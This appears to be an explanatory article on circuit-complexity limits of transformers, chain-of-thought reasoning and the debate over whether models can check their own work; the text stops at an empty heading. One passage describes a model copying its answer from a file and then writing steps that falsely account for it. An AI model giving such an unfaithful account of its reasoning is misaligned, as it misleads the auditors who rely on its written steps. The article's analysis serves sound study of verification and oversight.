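# Circuit depth limits and whether transformers can check their own reasoning steps

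## Transformers, circuits and what it means to check a step

The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models in use today. It produces text in small pieces and runs the same number of processing stages for each piece, however hard the question. Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies computations of this kind. It sorts problems by how many simple logic gates a circuit needs to solve them and how many of those gates must act in sequence. In recent years, researchers have used it to prove results about what a transformer can and cannot work out before it writes anything down.

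The proofs bear on the practical problem of checking the long reasoning that language models often write before they answer. The checker is often another language model, or the same one, with the same limit on its stages. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of a word. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes which token it is and its position in the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per position and outputs a new one for each, so a text of n tokens is represented by n vectors at every layer.

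Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. The layer computes three vectors from each position's vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at position i with the key at position j to get a score, then turns the scores for each i into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one. Position i receives the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. The vector for a pronoun can therefore take up information from the name it stands for, however far back the name is. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately. In models that generate text, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

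The last layer's output vector at the last position determines the next token. A pass is one run of the input through all the layers, which produces this prediction. Within a layer, the hardware can compute all positions at once because none depends on another's output from that layer. The layers must run in order because each one uses the output of the one before. An 80-layer network therefore does 80 rounds of work whether the input is a ten-word question or a whole book, though each round takes more computation for the book.

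To write more than one token, the model appends each new token to its input and runs again. Kolaitis and Sengupta define this recursively. If F(w) is the token that one pass produces on the text w, then the text after i passes is the text after i − 1 passes followed by F of that text. Chain of thought, or the chain for short, is the intermediate text that a model writes this way before its answer and reads back as input. The loop matters for depth because a result that first appears in the top layer can enter the bottom layer of a later pass only as a written token.

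### Gates, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, with no loops, that carries zeros and ones from its inputs to an output. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many gates a signal passes through, one after another, on the longest route to the output.

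A circuit with four gates can report whether two bits, x and y, differ. Both bits go to an OR gate and to an AND gate. The result of the AND gate goes through a NOT gate, and a final AND gate combines that with the result of the OR gate. The output is 1 when at least one of the bits is 1 and they are not both 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta's convention counts the inputs as gates too, which makes six. The longest path runs through AND, NOT and AND, so the depth is three.

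The same circuit can serve as a building block for parity, the problem of deciding whether a row of n bits contains an odd number of ones. Rearranging the blocks can greatly change the circuit's depth without changing its size. With eight bits, we can work from left to right, comparing the first two bits, then comparing the result with the third bit, and so on. This takes seven blocks in sequence, for a depth of 21. We can also arrange the seven blocks like a knockout tournament, with four in the first round, two in the second and one in the final, which reduces the depth to nine. With 1,024 bits, both methods use 1,023 blocks, but the tournament runs them in ten rounds, while the left-to-right method runs them one after another.

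A single circuit accepts inputs of one length. Theorists therefore study families, with one circuit for each length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. They usually also require that a simple procedure can generate the whole family. A proof that constant depth is not enough for a problem shows that any family of constant depth and reasonable size eventually fails as inputs get longer, but it may not establish the length at which the failures begin.

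### Five classes of problem

AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. Polynomial size means that the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. Adding two whole numbers is in AC0, even though people who add by hand carry digits from column to column. A carry reaches a column exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. An OR over several ANDs expresses this condition, so the circuit doesn't have to compute the carries one by one.

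TC0 is the same class with majority gates added. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Padded with constant zeros or ones, it can also test whether at least k of its inputs are 1, for any k, which lets the circuit count. To compute parity, one row of gates tests for every k whether the input has at least k ones, the next rows use the results to find the exact count, and an OR gate outputs 1 if that count is odd. Multiplication and sorting are also in TC0, and so is anything a transformer computes in one pass, under the assumptions about numerical precision that most of the theory makes.

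NC1 allows the depth to grow, but only as the logarithm of n, and its gates have at most two inputs. The tournament for parity is a circuit of this sort. A more typical problem in NC1 is evaluating a Boolean formula, which means finding the value of an expression such as ((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)) AND 1. The value here is 1. Formula evaluation is complete for NC1, meaning that if constant-depth circuits with majority gates could solve it, they could solve every other problem in the class. NC1 contains TC0, because a majority gate with many inputs can be replaced by a logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates.

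Logarithmic space, or L, is the class of problems that a machine can solve with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. That is enough memory to store a few positions in the input but not to copy it. For example, suppose each of n rooms has a sign naming the next room to enter, and the problem is to decide whether a walk from room 1 ever reaches room n. The machine needs to store only the current room and the number of moves so far. It can stop after n moves, because by then the walk has either reached room n or started repeating rooms.

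P, the largest of the five, contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow mentions the standard example of the determinant of an n × n matrix, which Gaussian elimination computes in polynomial time.

The classes nest:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

Only the first inclusion is known to be strict. Miklós Ajtai in 1983, and Furst, Saxe and Sipser in 1984, proved that no AC0 circuit family computes parity. Johan Håstad later showed that constant-depth circuits without majority gates need exponentially many gates to compute it. TC0 contains parity, so it is larger than AC0. The later inclusions are strongly believed to be strict, but this has not been proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even TC0 and P, the two ends of the remaining chain, could be equal, though hardly anyone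 expects it.

In one respect, a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ is close to what is already known. According to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems dated August 2026, a threshold circuit (one whose gates count, as majority gates do) of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute parity, with c ≈ 2.41. At depth five the exponent is roughly 1.012, so the bound is barely more than one wire per input bit. Yet a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, if it held for every c above 1 rather than just 2.41, would be enough to separate the two classes. The techniques that worked against AC0 probably can't prove such a bound, because Razborov and Rudich showed that techniques of their type fail against circuits that can produce convincingly random-looking output, and TC0 circuits very probably can.

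AI systems proved many results in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently did not separate TC0 from NC1. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index on Fortnow's website of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science. One of them shows that randomness adds no power to logarithmic-space computation, but none of the titles mentions a separation of TC0 from NC1. In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP and VNP differ, which settles the algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity that the proof does not supply a technique for separating the traditional classes.

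### Five cups

Five cups, numbered 1 to 5, stand in a row. A list of instructions says how to rearrange them, and the task is to name the final arrangement. If the instructions are to swap the first two cups, move the last cup to the front, and reverse the first three, the row goes from 1 2 3 4 5 to 2 1 3 4 5, then to 5 2 1 3 4, then to 1 2 5 3 4. The order of the instructions matters, since exchanging the first two would change the final row to 2 5 1 3 4. Mathematicians call this the word problem of a finite group; a plainer name is the "running-product problem".

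The obvious method is to carry out the instructions one at a time. This is serial, because applying the 500th rearrangement requires knowing the order of the cups after the 499th. It needs very little memory, since five cups have only 120 arrangements, but a list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 sequential steps.

A less obvious method is to merge the instructions in pairs. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so one can merge the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all in parallel. A thousand instructions become 500, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. Merging two rearrangements takes a small circuit whose size does not depend on the length of the list, so the total depth grows as the logarithm of that length, and the problem is in NC1. But a million instructions take 20 rounds, and a network with a constant number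 of layers will have too few once the list is long enough.

Some lists of instructions have a shortcut. If every instruction is "move the last cup to the front", the final arrangement depends only on the remainder when the number of instructions is divided by five, which a TC0 circuit can compute by counting. Nobody has found such a shortcut for arbitrary rearrangements of five cups, and there is good reason to think none exists, because the problem is complete for NC1, as formula evaluation is. A task is serial, in the sense that matters for transformers, if no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size solves it on all inputs. Tracking the cups is serial if and only if TC0 and NC1 differ.

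### Four things that "checking" can mean

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups for that. But given a list of 300 names, a checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs, and it can look them all up in parallel.

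A page of reasoning, though, is harder to check than a list of names. Suppose a model receives 1,000 rearrangements of the cups, writes down the row after each one, and then answers. A person checking this work might want to know any of four things.

One question is whether a step follows from the earlier steps, for example whether applying the 412th instruction to line 411 gives line 412. This is a question of logic or arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the lines. Its difficulty depends on the gap, which is the unwritten work between one written step and the next. Here the gap is one rearrangement, but it would be a hundred if the model had written only every hundredth line.

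Whether each step is valid and whether the final answer is right are separate questions. In a 1,000-step solution, an error at step 412 can make the answer wrong even if the other 999 steps are valid. A second error may cancel the first, so that the model reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. The model may also miscopy an instruction at the start and then reason correctly from the miscopied version.

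An auditor may care less about whether the steps are correct than about whether a particular model would have written them. A company might have promised one model and run a cheaper one, or someone might have edited the chain. Correct steps don't settle this, since a different model could have written them too. Running the model again may not settle it either. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that one pass is deterministic, but that systems often pick the next token at random from the likely candidates. A rerun can then produce different text, unless the auditor knows the random seed or the system always picks the most likely token.

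The last question is whether the text shows how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model copied the final arrangement from a file it had read, then wrote out the 1,000 lines afterwards. Every step follows, the answer is right and the text is the model's own, but it is a false account of where the answer came from. A chain full of mistakes can also be an accurate record of how a model went wrong.

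Circuit complexity applies most directly to steps and answers, because deciding whether they are correct is a computational problem with a definite input and a yes-or-no answer. It applies less directly to how the model reached its answer, because long serial computations may not fit into one forward pass.

Some researchers conclude from the depth limits that models cannot reliably check their own work, because there are steps and answers that a checker with a constant number of layers cannot verify. Others reply that a chain of thought divides long work into short steps, which even a shallow checker can verify in one pass. Still others think the limits help an outside auditor, since a model that cannot do long serial work in one pass has to write out that work as text that people can read.

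## What one pass can compute and what written steps add

All three positions start from the theorem that whatever a transformer computes in one pass lies in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved it in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by constructing, for each input length n, a circuit that gives the same output as the transformer, and then working out its depth.

### One pass as a shallow circuit

The proof assumes that the vector at each position takes up at most c log₂ n bits, where c is a constant and n is the number of tokens in the input. This is enough to store the indices of a few other positions, but not the whole text. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any computer program relied on numbers with infinitely many digits, which no machine can store.

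A string of c log₂ n bits can take only n^c values, so a circuit can compute any function of it by looking up the answer in a table. NOT gates supply the negated input bits, and one AND gate for each possible input outputs 1 when that input is present. For each bit of the answer, an OR gate combines the outputs of the AND gates whose inputs should make that bit 1. The circuit has depth three and polynomial size, though the polynomial can be extremely large. A real model's vector may hold several thousand 16-bit numbers, and a table for it would have more rows than there are atoms in the universe. But the theorem is about depth, which stays at three however many rows the table has.

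Most of the work in a layer involves only one or two vectors at a time, so tables can do it. The exception is that attention adds up contributions from all n positions, which together have too many bits for a table. Majority gates can count, and adding n numbers of this size is in TC0. If d⊕ is the depth of a circuit for such a sum, a layer breaks down as follows:

- tables compute the attention scores for all pairs of positions at once (depth 3);
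- adding circuits total the scores for each position (depth d⊕);
- tables divide each score by its total and multiply the result by the right vector (depth 3);
- adding circuits sum these products for each position (depth d⊕);
- tables apply the feed-forward network (depth 3).

One layer becomes a circuit of depth 9 + 2d⊕. Another table at the start turns tokens into vectors and adds depth 3, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. This depth doesn't depend on the text length n, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

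Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a machine with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for any given length, since it only needs to track its current layer, position and table row. This makes the circuit family uniform, so it can be compared directly with ordinary classes such as L and P. That comparison is harder for a family with an unrelated circuit for every length, because its circuits can contain hard-coded answers that no algorithm could find. If TC0 is smaller than P, for example, one pass cannot exactly solve systems of linear equations of every size.

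The parallel processing that makes transformers quick to train also keeps the circuit shallow, which causes the limit and gives the paper its title. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have a similar weakness.

### Fewer bits, more bits

Real hardware doesn't give each number more bits as the text gets longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore studied models that store each number in a constant number of bits. They proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that one pass of such a model lies in AC0, the class without majority gates.

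The reason is that a sum with a fixed number of bits can count only up to a limit. If a running total can't go above 255 and any larger result is rounded down to 255, adding more ones at that point leaves it unchanged, so it no longer shows whether the number of ones is odd or even. More generally, rounded addition preserves order: if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after the same number is added to both. Repeatedly adding the same number therefore can't make a total cycle between values, as a counter that alternates between odd and even must. A classical theorem places machines without such cycles in AC0.

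One pass stays in TC0 even when each number has polynomially many bits. The table argument can't show this, since a table for n² bits would need 2^(n²) rows. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) replaces the tables with arithmetic. TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers with polynomially many bits, and they can approximate the exponentials in the attention weights by the first terms of a series. The hard part is adding n floating-point numbers of very different sizes. Chiang's circuit groups them into blocks of similar size and adds each block exactly. Only the two largest block sums can affect the rounded result.

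Chiang gives the example of Boolean formulas. A transformer can check in one pass whether a formula's brackets match, however long the formula is. But it can decide in one pass whether formulas of every length are true only if TC0 and NC1 are equal.

These proofs differ in how they treat rounding. Chiang assumes the model adds all n numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Li and colleagues object that hardware rounds after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the numbers. With this kind of rounding and about log n bits, they proved the TC0 bound for fixed-point numbers but left the floating-point case open. The fixed-point bound is tight, because constant-depth transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with the input.

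### Why five cups are hard enough

David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cups problem is complete for NC1. His proof turns any circuit of logarithmic depth into a list of instructions for the cups, and the circuit's output can be read from their final order. Each instruction depends on a single input bit, for example "if bit 7 is 1, move the last cup to the front; otherwise do nothing".

The main trick is to build an AND gate by rearranging a row of cups. Move A takes the last cup to the front, and move B turns a row a b c d e into b d a e c. Doing A, doing B, undoing A and then undoing B takes the row from 1 2 3 4 5 to 5 1 2 3 4, then 1 3 5 4 2, then 3 5 4 2 1, and finally 4 3 1 5 2. Now suppose we do and undo A only if a bit x is 1, and do and undo B only if a bit y is 1. If x is 0, we only do B and undo it, so the row returns to 1 2 3 4 5. The same happens with A if y is 0. The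 row changes only if both bits are 1.

A NOT gate is easier. If a list of instructions does A when x is 1 and has no effect when x is 0, we can add "undo A" at the end. The new list has no effect when x is 1 and undoes A when x is 0. AND and NOT gates together can replace OR gates.

One AND gate can feed into another because its combined move sends the cups around a single cycle through all five places, just as A and B do, and renumbering the places turns any such move into any other. The whole four-part list can therefore replace A or B in a larger four-part list. Each AND gate uses the lists for its two inputs twice, so every level of the circuit makes the list at most four times as long. A circuit of depth k log₂ n becomes a list of at most 4^(k log₂ n) = n^(2k) instructions, which is polynomial in n. With four cups or fewer, nested moves of this kind eventually cancel out, and constant-depth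 circuits with counting gates can track the row.

Each instruction depends on only one input bit, so writing out the list takes almost no depth. A constant-depth circuit that solved the cups problem at every length could therefore evaluate every circuit in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer within the TC0 bound can track five cups through lists of every length in one pass.

The difficulty extends to tasks that look more like reasoning. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) considered a prompt that lists the links of two separate chains of points in arbitrary order, then gives a starting point. The task is to name the last point of the chain containing the starting point. They showed that a constant-depth circuit for this task would yield a constant-depth circuit for the cups problem, so a single pass can't solve the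 task at all lengths if TC0 and NC1 differ. Writing a fixed number of tokens before answering doesn't change this.

Both limits assume the still unproved separation of TC0 from NC1.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture. The task is to read one entry from each of L lookup tables in sequence. Each entry helps determine which entry to read in the next table, and a query at the end of the prompt supplies the rest of each address. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, so the last one needed comes first. In a decoder, the type of transformer that generates text, no position can use information from later positions, so the positions that hold this table can't take into account which entry the model will need.

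Chen and colleagues prove that no decoder with L layers can solve this task if H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d the size of the vectors each head handles and p the number of bits per number. The proof models the layers as rounds of communication between players in a line, each holding one part of the prompt. In each round, players can question those who hold earlier parts, but the replies have limited length. After every round, the players further down the line still can't tell apart a large set of possible tables. After L rounds, the player who must answer has received the same messages for many versions of the last table, some of which require different answers.

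This result is important in theory, but it doesn't constrain models of realistic size. For a two-layer model reading a million tokens, the right-hand side of the inequality is 1,000,000^(1/256), or about 1.06. The theorem rules out only models with H · d · p below 1.06, and no useful transformer is that small. Adding layers weakens the bound further.

The theorem also uses a different task for each number of layers, whereas the cup task alone would be too hard for any fixed number of layers if TC0 and NC1 differ. The task for L layers is easy for a small model with L + 1 layers, or for a one-layer model that writes down the L intermediate results. An encoder, in which every position can draw on every other, needs only about log L layers. Chen and colleagues point out that proving a comparable bound for encoders would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, which is why they could prove one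 only for decoders.

### What a written token adds

Li and colleagues showed that a chain of T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates, because each written token returns a result to the bottom layer. The model writes the value of one gate per token, always after the values of that gate's inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the feed-forward network combines them. The position encodings, which tell the model where each token is in the text, also store the circuit's wiring. Each token needs only a constant number of layers however deep the circuit is, and the number of tokens depends only on the number of gates.

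In this proof the wiring can be different for every input length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) used a single transformer for all lengths and had it simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape to read and write symbols. Each token in the chain records one step of the machine. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

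If CoT(t(n)) is the class of problems that transformers can solve with t(n) tokens of chain, their results come to this, leaving out logarithmic factors:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

TIME(t(n)) is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps. When the number of tokens is polynomial, the lower and upper bounds on what transformers can solve both become P, so transformers with chains of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in P. The lower bound, which says that transformers writing t(n) tokens can solve every problem in TIME(t(n)), assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the layers normalise their inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical.

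Five cups need far less than that, because a chain that gives the row after each instruction grows only in proportion to the length of the list. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers. With a chain, even models with few layers learned the task. In a control experiment, the models received the intermediate rows as extra training targets but did not write them out and read them back. They still failed, so the richer training signal alone does not explain the benefit.

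A chain of about log n tokens adds almost no computational power. With a two-word vocabulary, there are only 2^T possible chains of T tokens, which is n chains when T = log₂ n. A circuit can check all n in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the model would have written at that point, and take the answer from the chain that passes. Checking all the tokens of a finished chain takes no more depth than writing one of them, up to a constant, so the circuit needs only constant depth and the class remains TC0, or AC0 with constant precision. This method is useless for a chain of 1,000 tokens, because there would be 2^1,000 chains to check.

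It is harder to establish how much longer than log n a chain must be. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, did so for a simplified transformer in which each attention head picks out a single position. In this model, a chain for parity must grow in proportion to the length of the input. They show that fixing some of the input bits can restrict the attention heads so that whatever the model computes at any position depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is short, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, and therefore the answer. The model then gives the same answer whatever the values of the bits that are still free, even though flipping any one of them changes the parity.

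The same argument applies to problems that a machine with fixed memory can solve by reading the input once, such as parity and the cups. If such a problem is in AC0, the simplified transformer needs no chain; otherwise, the chain must grow linearly with the input's length. This bound doesn't rely on a conjecture, but the proof doesn't cover ordinary attention, which can average over many positions.

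### Filler tokens and extra layers

A model could also write meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, and use the extra positions for hidden computation. This lets it do more work in parallel, but the dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they carry no results back to the bottom layer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a model with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 even if the number of filler tokens or the size of its vectors grows polynomially with input length.

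Experiments have mostly agreed that writing dots helps a model less than writing out its reasoning. Li and colleagues cite an early test by Jason Wei and others in which a model that wrote dots instead of reasoning did no better than one that answered immediately. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity, dots helped much less than written partial results, even when the row of dots was much longer than the input.

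Extra layers are more powerful. In the same 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal consider transformers that repeat a block of layers about log n times on an input of length n. Such a model can track the cups by merging instructions in pairs. It can also decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Each round of layers doubles the maximum path length checked for every pair of points, by looking for a midpoint connected to both by shorter paths. The construction for n points uses n³ filler tokens as workspace, so filler can help when the model has enough depth.

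Log n extra layers achieve this when log n written tokens do not, because a layer passes on a whole vector at every position, while a token passes on only one choice from the vocabulary. Logarithmic depth still isn't enough to solve linear equations or evaluate arbitrary circuits unless every problem in P has an efficient parallel algorithm, which few theorists expect.

### What the theorems leave open

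The TC0 bound doesn't rule out success at any particular length. In the log-depth construction, about 4 log₂ n + 5 layers are enough to track cups through n instructions if each layer can have its own weights. By this formula, 32 layers can handle a list of about 107 instructions, and 80 layers a list of about 440,000. An 80-layer model could therefore in principle do the task in one pass on any list a user is likely to type in, even if TC0 and NC1 differ. Experiments are needed to determine what lengths trained models can actually handle.

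The limits also concern exact solutions. For many problems, the theorems do not rule out a useful model that gets a few rare inputs wrong. Merrill and Sabharwal note that some of the limits extend to approximate answers when the problem is known to be hard to approximate.

For the cups, though, getting most lists right is not much easier than getting them all right. We can disguise any list by adding a random rearrangement after each instruction, undoing it just before the next one, and merging these extra moves into the instructions. The disguised list looks completely random, but we can recover the original result by undoing the last rearrangement in the answer. If a shallow circuit were right on 90% of random lists, we could solve any list by running the circuit on many disguised copies in parallel and taking the most common answer. Under the usual assumptions, a fixed number of layers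 must therefore eventually fail on a sizeable share of random lists as the lists get longer.

The theorems also concern what a transformer could compute with some choice of weights, which may not be the weights that training finds. Parity is in TC0, and theorists have constructed transformers that compute it in one pass, yet trained transformers consistently perform poorly on it when inputs are long. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to parity's sensitivity, since flipping any bit changes the answer. A transformer can represent such a function only with very finely tuned weights, which ordinary training rarely finds.

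Written steps that would solve a problem may still be hard for a model to learn. Ran-Milo and colleagues analysed how a one-layer transformer learns a chain-following task by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct final answers. If enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain, the model learns to follow the links one at a time and can then solve problems that start much further from the end. If such easy problems are too rare, even exponentially long training leaves its behaviour almost unchanged. The proof covers a simplified transformer, but experiments under looser assumptions showed the same pattern.

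A model may also learn a chain that works only at the lengths it saw in training. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied which chains a transformer can learn from short examples and still generate correctly on longer ones. They used C-RASP, a small formal language whose programs count and compare tokens. Earlier work had shown that, under an idealised account of training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP can express. Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can generate a chain from a fixed vocabulary, the problem that the chain solves is in TC0, the class a transformer can already reach in one pass. For problems outside TC0, the idealised account then predicts that models will fail on sufficiently longer inputs, however long the training examples are.

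The trouble comes from two operations, copying arbitrary text and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. To write line 412 of the cups solution, for example, a model must find instruction 412 among a thousand similar ones, and a method that works on lists of 30 may not work on the longer list. Kraus and colleagues put a unique label, which they call a signpost, next to each item and repeat the labels in the chain, which also records each change together with the old value. They proved that, with an unlimited supply of labels, transformers can learn chains that simulate any Turing machine and generalise to longer inputs, using a number of tokens proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length. A real model can process only a limited amount of text, so it would need only a limited number of labels.

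Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer models on sequences of up to 30 items and found that labels let the models track cups on lists about 1.7 times as long as those in training. Recording the changes as well improved the results further. Labels also helped models without special training. When the researchers prompted three open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to number the items as they worked, accuracy on the cup-tracking and Boolean formula tasks generally rose, and the gains were larger on longer inputs.

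## The view that models cannot reliably check their own work

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, July 2025) presents the best-publicised case for this view, based on the number of operations a model performs rather than its number of layers. Sikka and Sikka conclude that beyond a certain level of complexity, language models can neither carry out tasks correctly nor verify that another model has done so. Their proof has several gaps, but the limits on circuit depth support a similar conclusion about a narrower set of cases.

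### An argument from counting operations

In one pass over a text of N tokens, attention compares the tokens pair by pair, which takes about N² · d operations if each token's vector has d numbers. The rest of the network adds a term proportional to N · d², which Sikka and Sikka leave out because modern models can read a million tokens or more, far more than d. The total depends on the length of the text, not the difficulty of the question. Sikka and Sikka report that a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens, whether the user wants an explanation of renewable energy or the answer to a riddle about squares.

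They infer that a model cannot correctly carry out any task that needs more than N² · d steps. Their examples include multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the textbook method, and listing all n^k strings of k tokens from a vocabulary of n. They state as a theorem that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, the model will unavoidably hallucinate. They use "hallucinate" broadly, to include giving the right answer by accident without carrying out the task correctly.

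The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. By this theorem, computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps on an input of length n, but not in about n².

The claim about checking is a corollary. Suppose one agent carries out a task that takes n³ steps and a second agent checks the result. The second agent is also a language model, so it is limited to the same N² · d operations per pass. Sikka and Sikka say that a reliable check would in general take at least n³ steps too, and that checking is often harder than the task. Their main example is the travelling-salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. They argue that a checker without shortcuts must compare a proposed route with all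 (n − 1)!/2 possible routes to confirm that it is the shortest. For 20 cities that is about 6 × 10^16, which they round up to 10^17.

They think reasoning models are subject to the same limit, though they call this an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis for later. One reason is that each reasoning token still comes from a pass of the same limited complexity, and a single reasoning step may need more than that. The other is that models can write far fewer tokens than many tasks would require. They cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Farajtabar and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy collapsed completely beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

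### The debate in January 2026

The paper attracted little attention until January 2026, when the magazine Wired featured it. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, told Wired that there was "no way they can be reliable", referring to AI agents. Frank Landymore reported the remark on the news site Futurism, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. Sikka also agreed that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants. But he conceded that the limit applies to a "pure" language model, and that engineers can build components around the model that overcome it. A proof assistant, which checks formal proofs mechanically, would be one such component.

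A year earlier, Quanta Magazine (2025) had already described research showing "hard mathematical bounds" on the problems transformers can solve. AI companies mostly accepted that models would keep making mistakes but disagreed about what followed. According to Landymore, OpenAI researchers had conceded that accuracy would never reach 100%, but they denied that hallucinations were inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. Similarly, a checker can avoid being wrong about problems that are too long for it by replying "I can't tell", though this makes it less useful.

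Some computer scientists and programmers objected to the proof itself. In a thread titled *Hallucination Stations* on the forum Lobsters, a user called hwayne correctly objected that the paper makes two basic mistakes. It treats the computation for one token as if it were the computation for the whole output, and it assumes that checking a solution takes as long as finding it.

### What the count leaves out

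As hwayne pointed out, the paper's reasoning implies that a computer processor could not sort a list, because it does only a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle. A processor sorts a list by running for many cycles, and a model can likewise write many tokens. If a model writes T tokens after a prompt of N tokens, and the system stores the results for earlier positions instead of recomputing them, attention takes about (N + T)² · d operations. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 100,000, attention takes about 10,000 times as many operations as it does for the prompt alone.

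A single reasoning step may be too hard for one pass, but the model can break it into smaller steps, and Li and colleagues showed that a step can be as small as one logic gate. The argument about token budgets is stronger, because no model can write out 10^17 routes. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle from the Apple study that Sikka and Sikka mention, 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves, which is more than most models can write in one answer. But this is a limit on producing long solutions, and it is little evidence about whether models can check them. Checking a move only requires making sure that the disc was on top of its pile and did not land on a smaller one.

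Matrix multiplication is a poor example even for a single pass. Two n × n matrices have 2n² entries, so a prompt containing them has at least 2n² tokens. The formula N² · d then allows at least 4n⁴ · d operations, more than the n³ the task needs. The task is also shallow, because each entry of the product is a sum of n separate multiplications, which a circuit can do in parallel, and adding the results is in TC0.

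The cup task is a better example, although it takes very little computation. A thousand instructions require a few thousand elementary operations, while the small Llama model performs a hundred billion on a 17-token prompt. The task is hard because the number of rounds it needs grows with the length of the list. Counting operations therefore rules out a task that one pass can do, and it allows the cup task, which one pass probably can't do on long lists.

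The time hierarchy theorem doesn't show that the tasks in the paper are hard, either, because its proof uses a problem constructed to be hard. Roughly, the input is a program, and the task is to output the opposite of what that program would output within n² steps when run on its own text. If a program solved this problem in fewer than n² steps, then given its own text it would have to output the opposite of its own output, which is impossible. This is called a diagonal argument, and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns that the practical implications of such arguments need careful discussion.

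To show that a familiar task is as hard as the artificial one, someone has to prove that the familiar task can express the artificial one. Theorists have done this for some problems, including one about Petri nets (a type of flow diagram) that Sikka and Sikka also mention. They have not done it for route planning, and they could not do it for multiplying matrices in n³ steps, because faster methods exist.

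Researchers have proved very little about how many operations familiar tasks require, such as deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Until recently, the best lower bounds on the size of general circuits for problems of this kind grew only linearly with the size of the input, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. An OpenAI model improved on this in November 2026. The website Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the proof and extended its formal version to ordinary Boolean circuits in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*. The new bound is n(log n)^η, where η is an unspecified positive number, which is still far below n³.

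### Checking a matrix product

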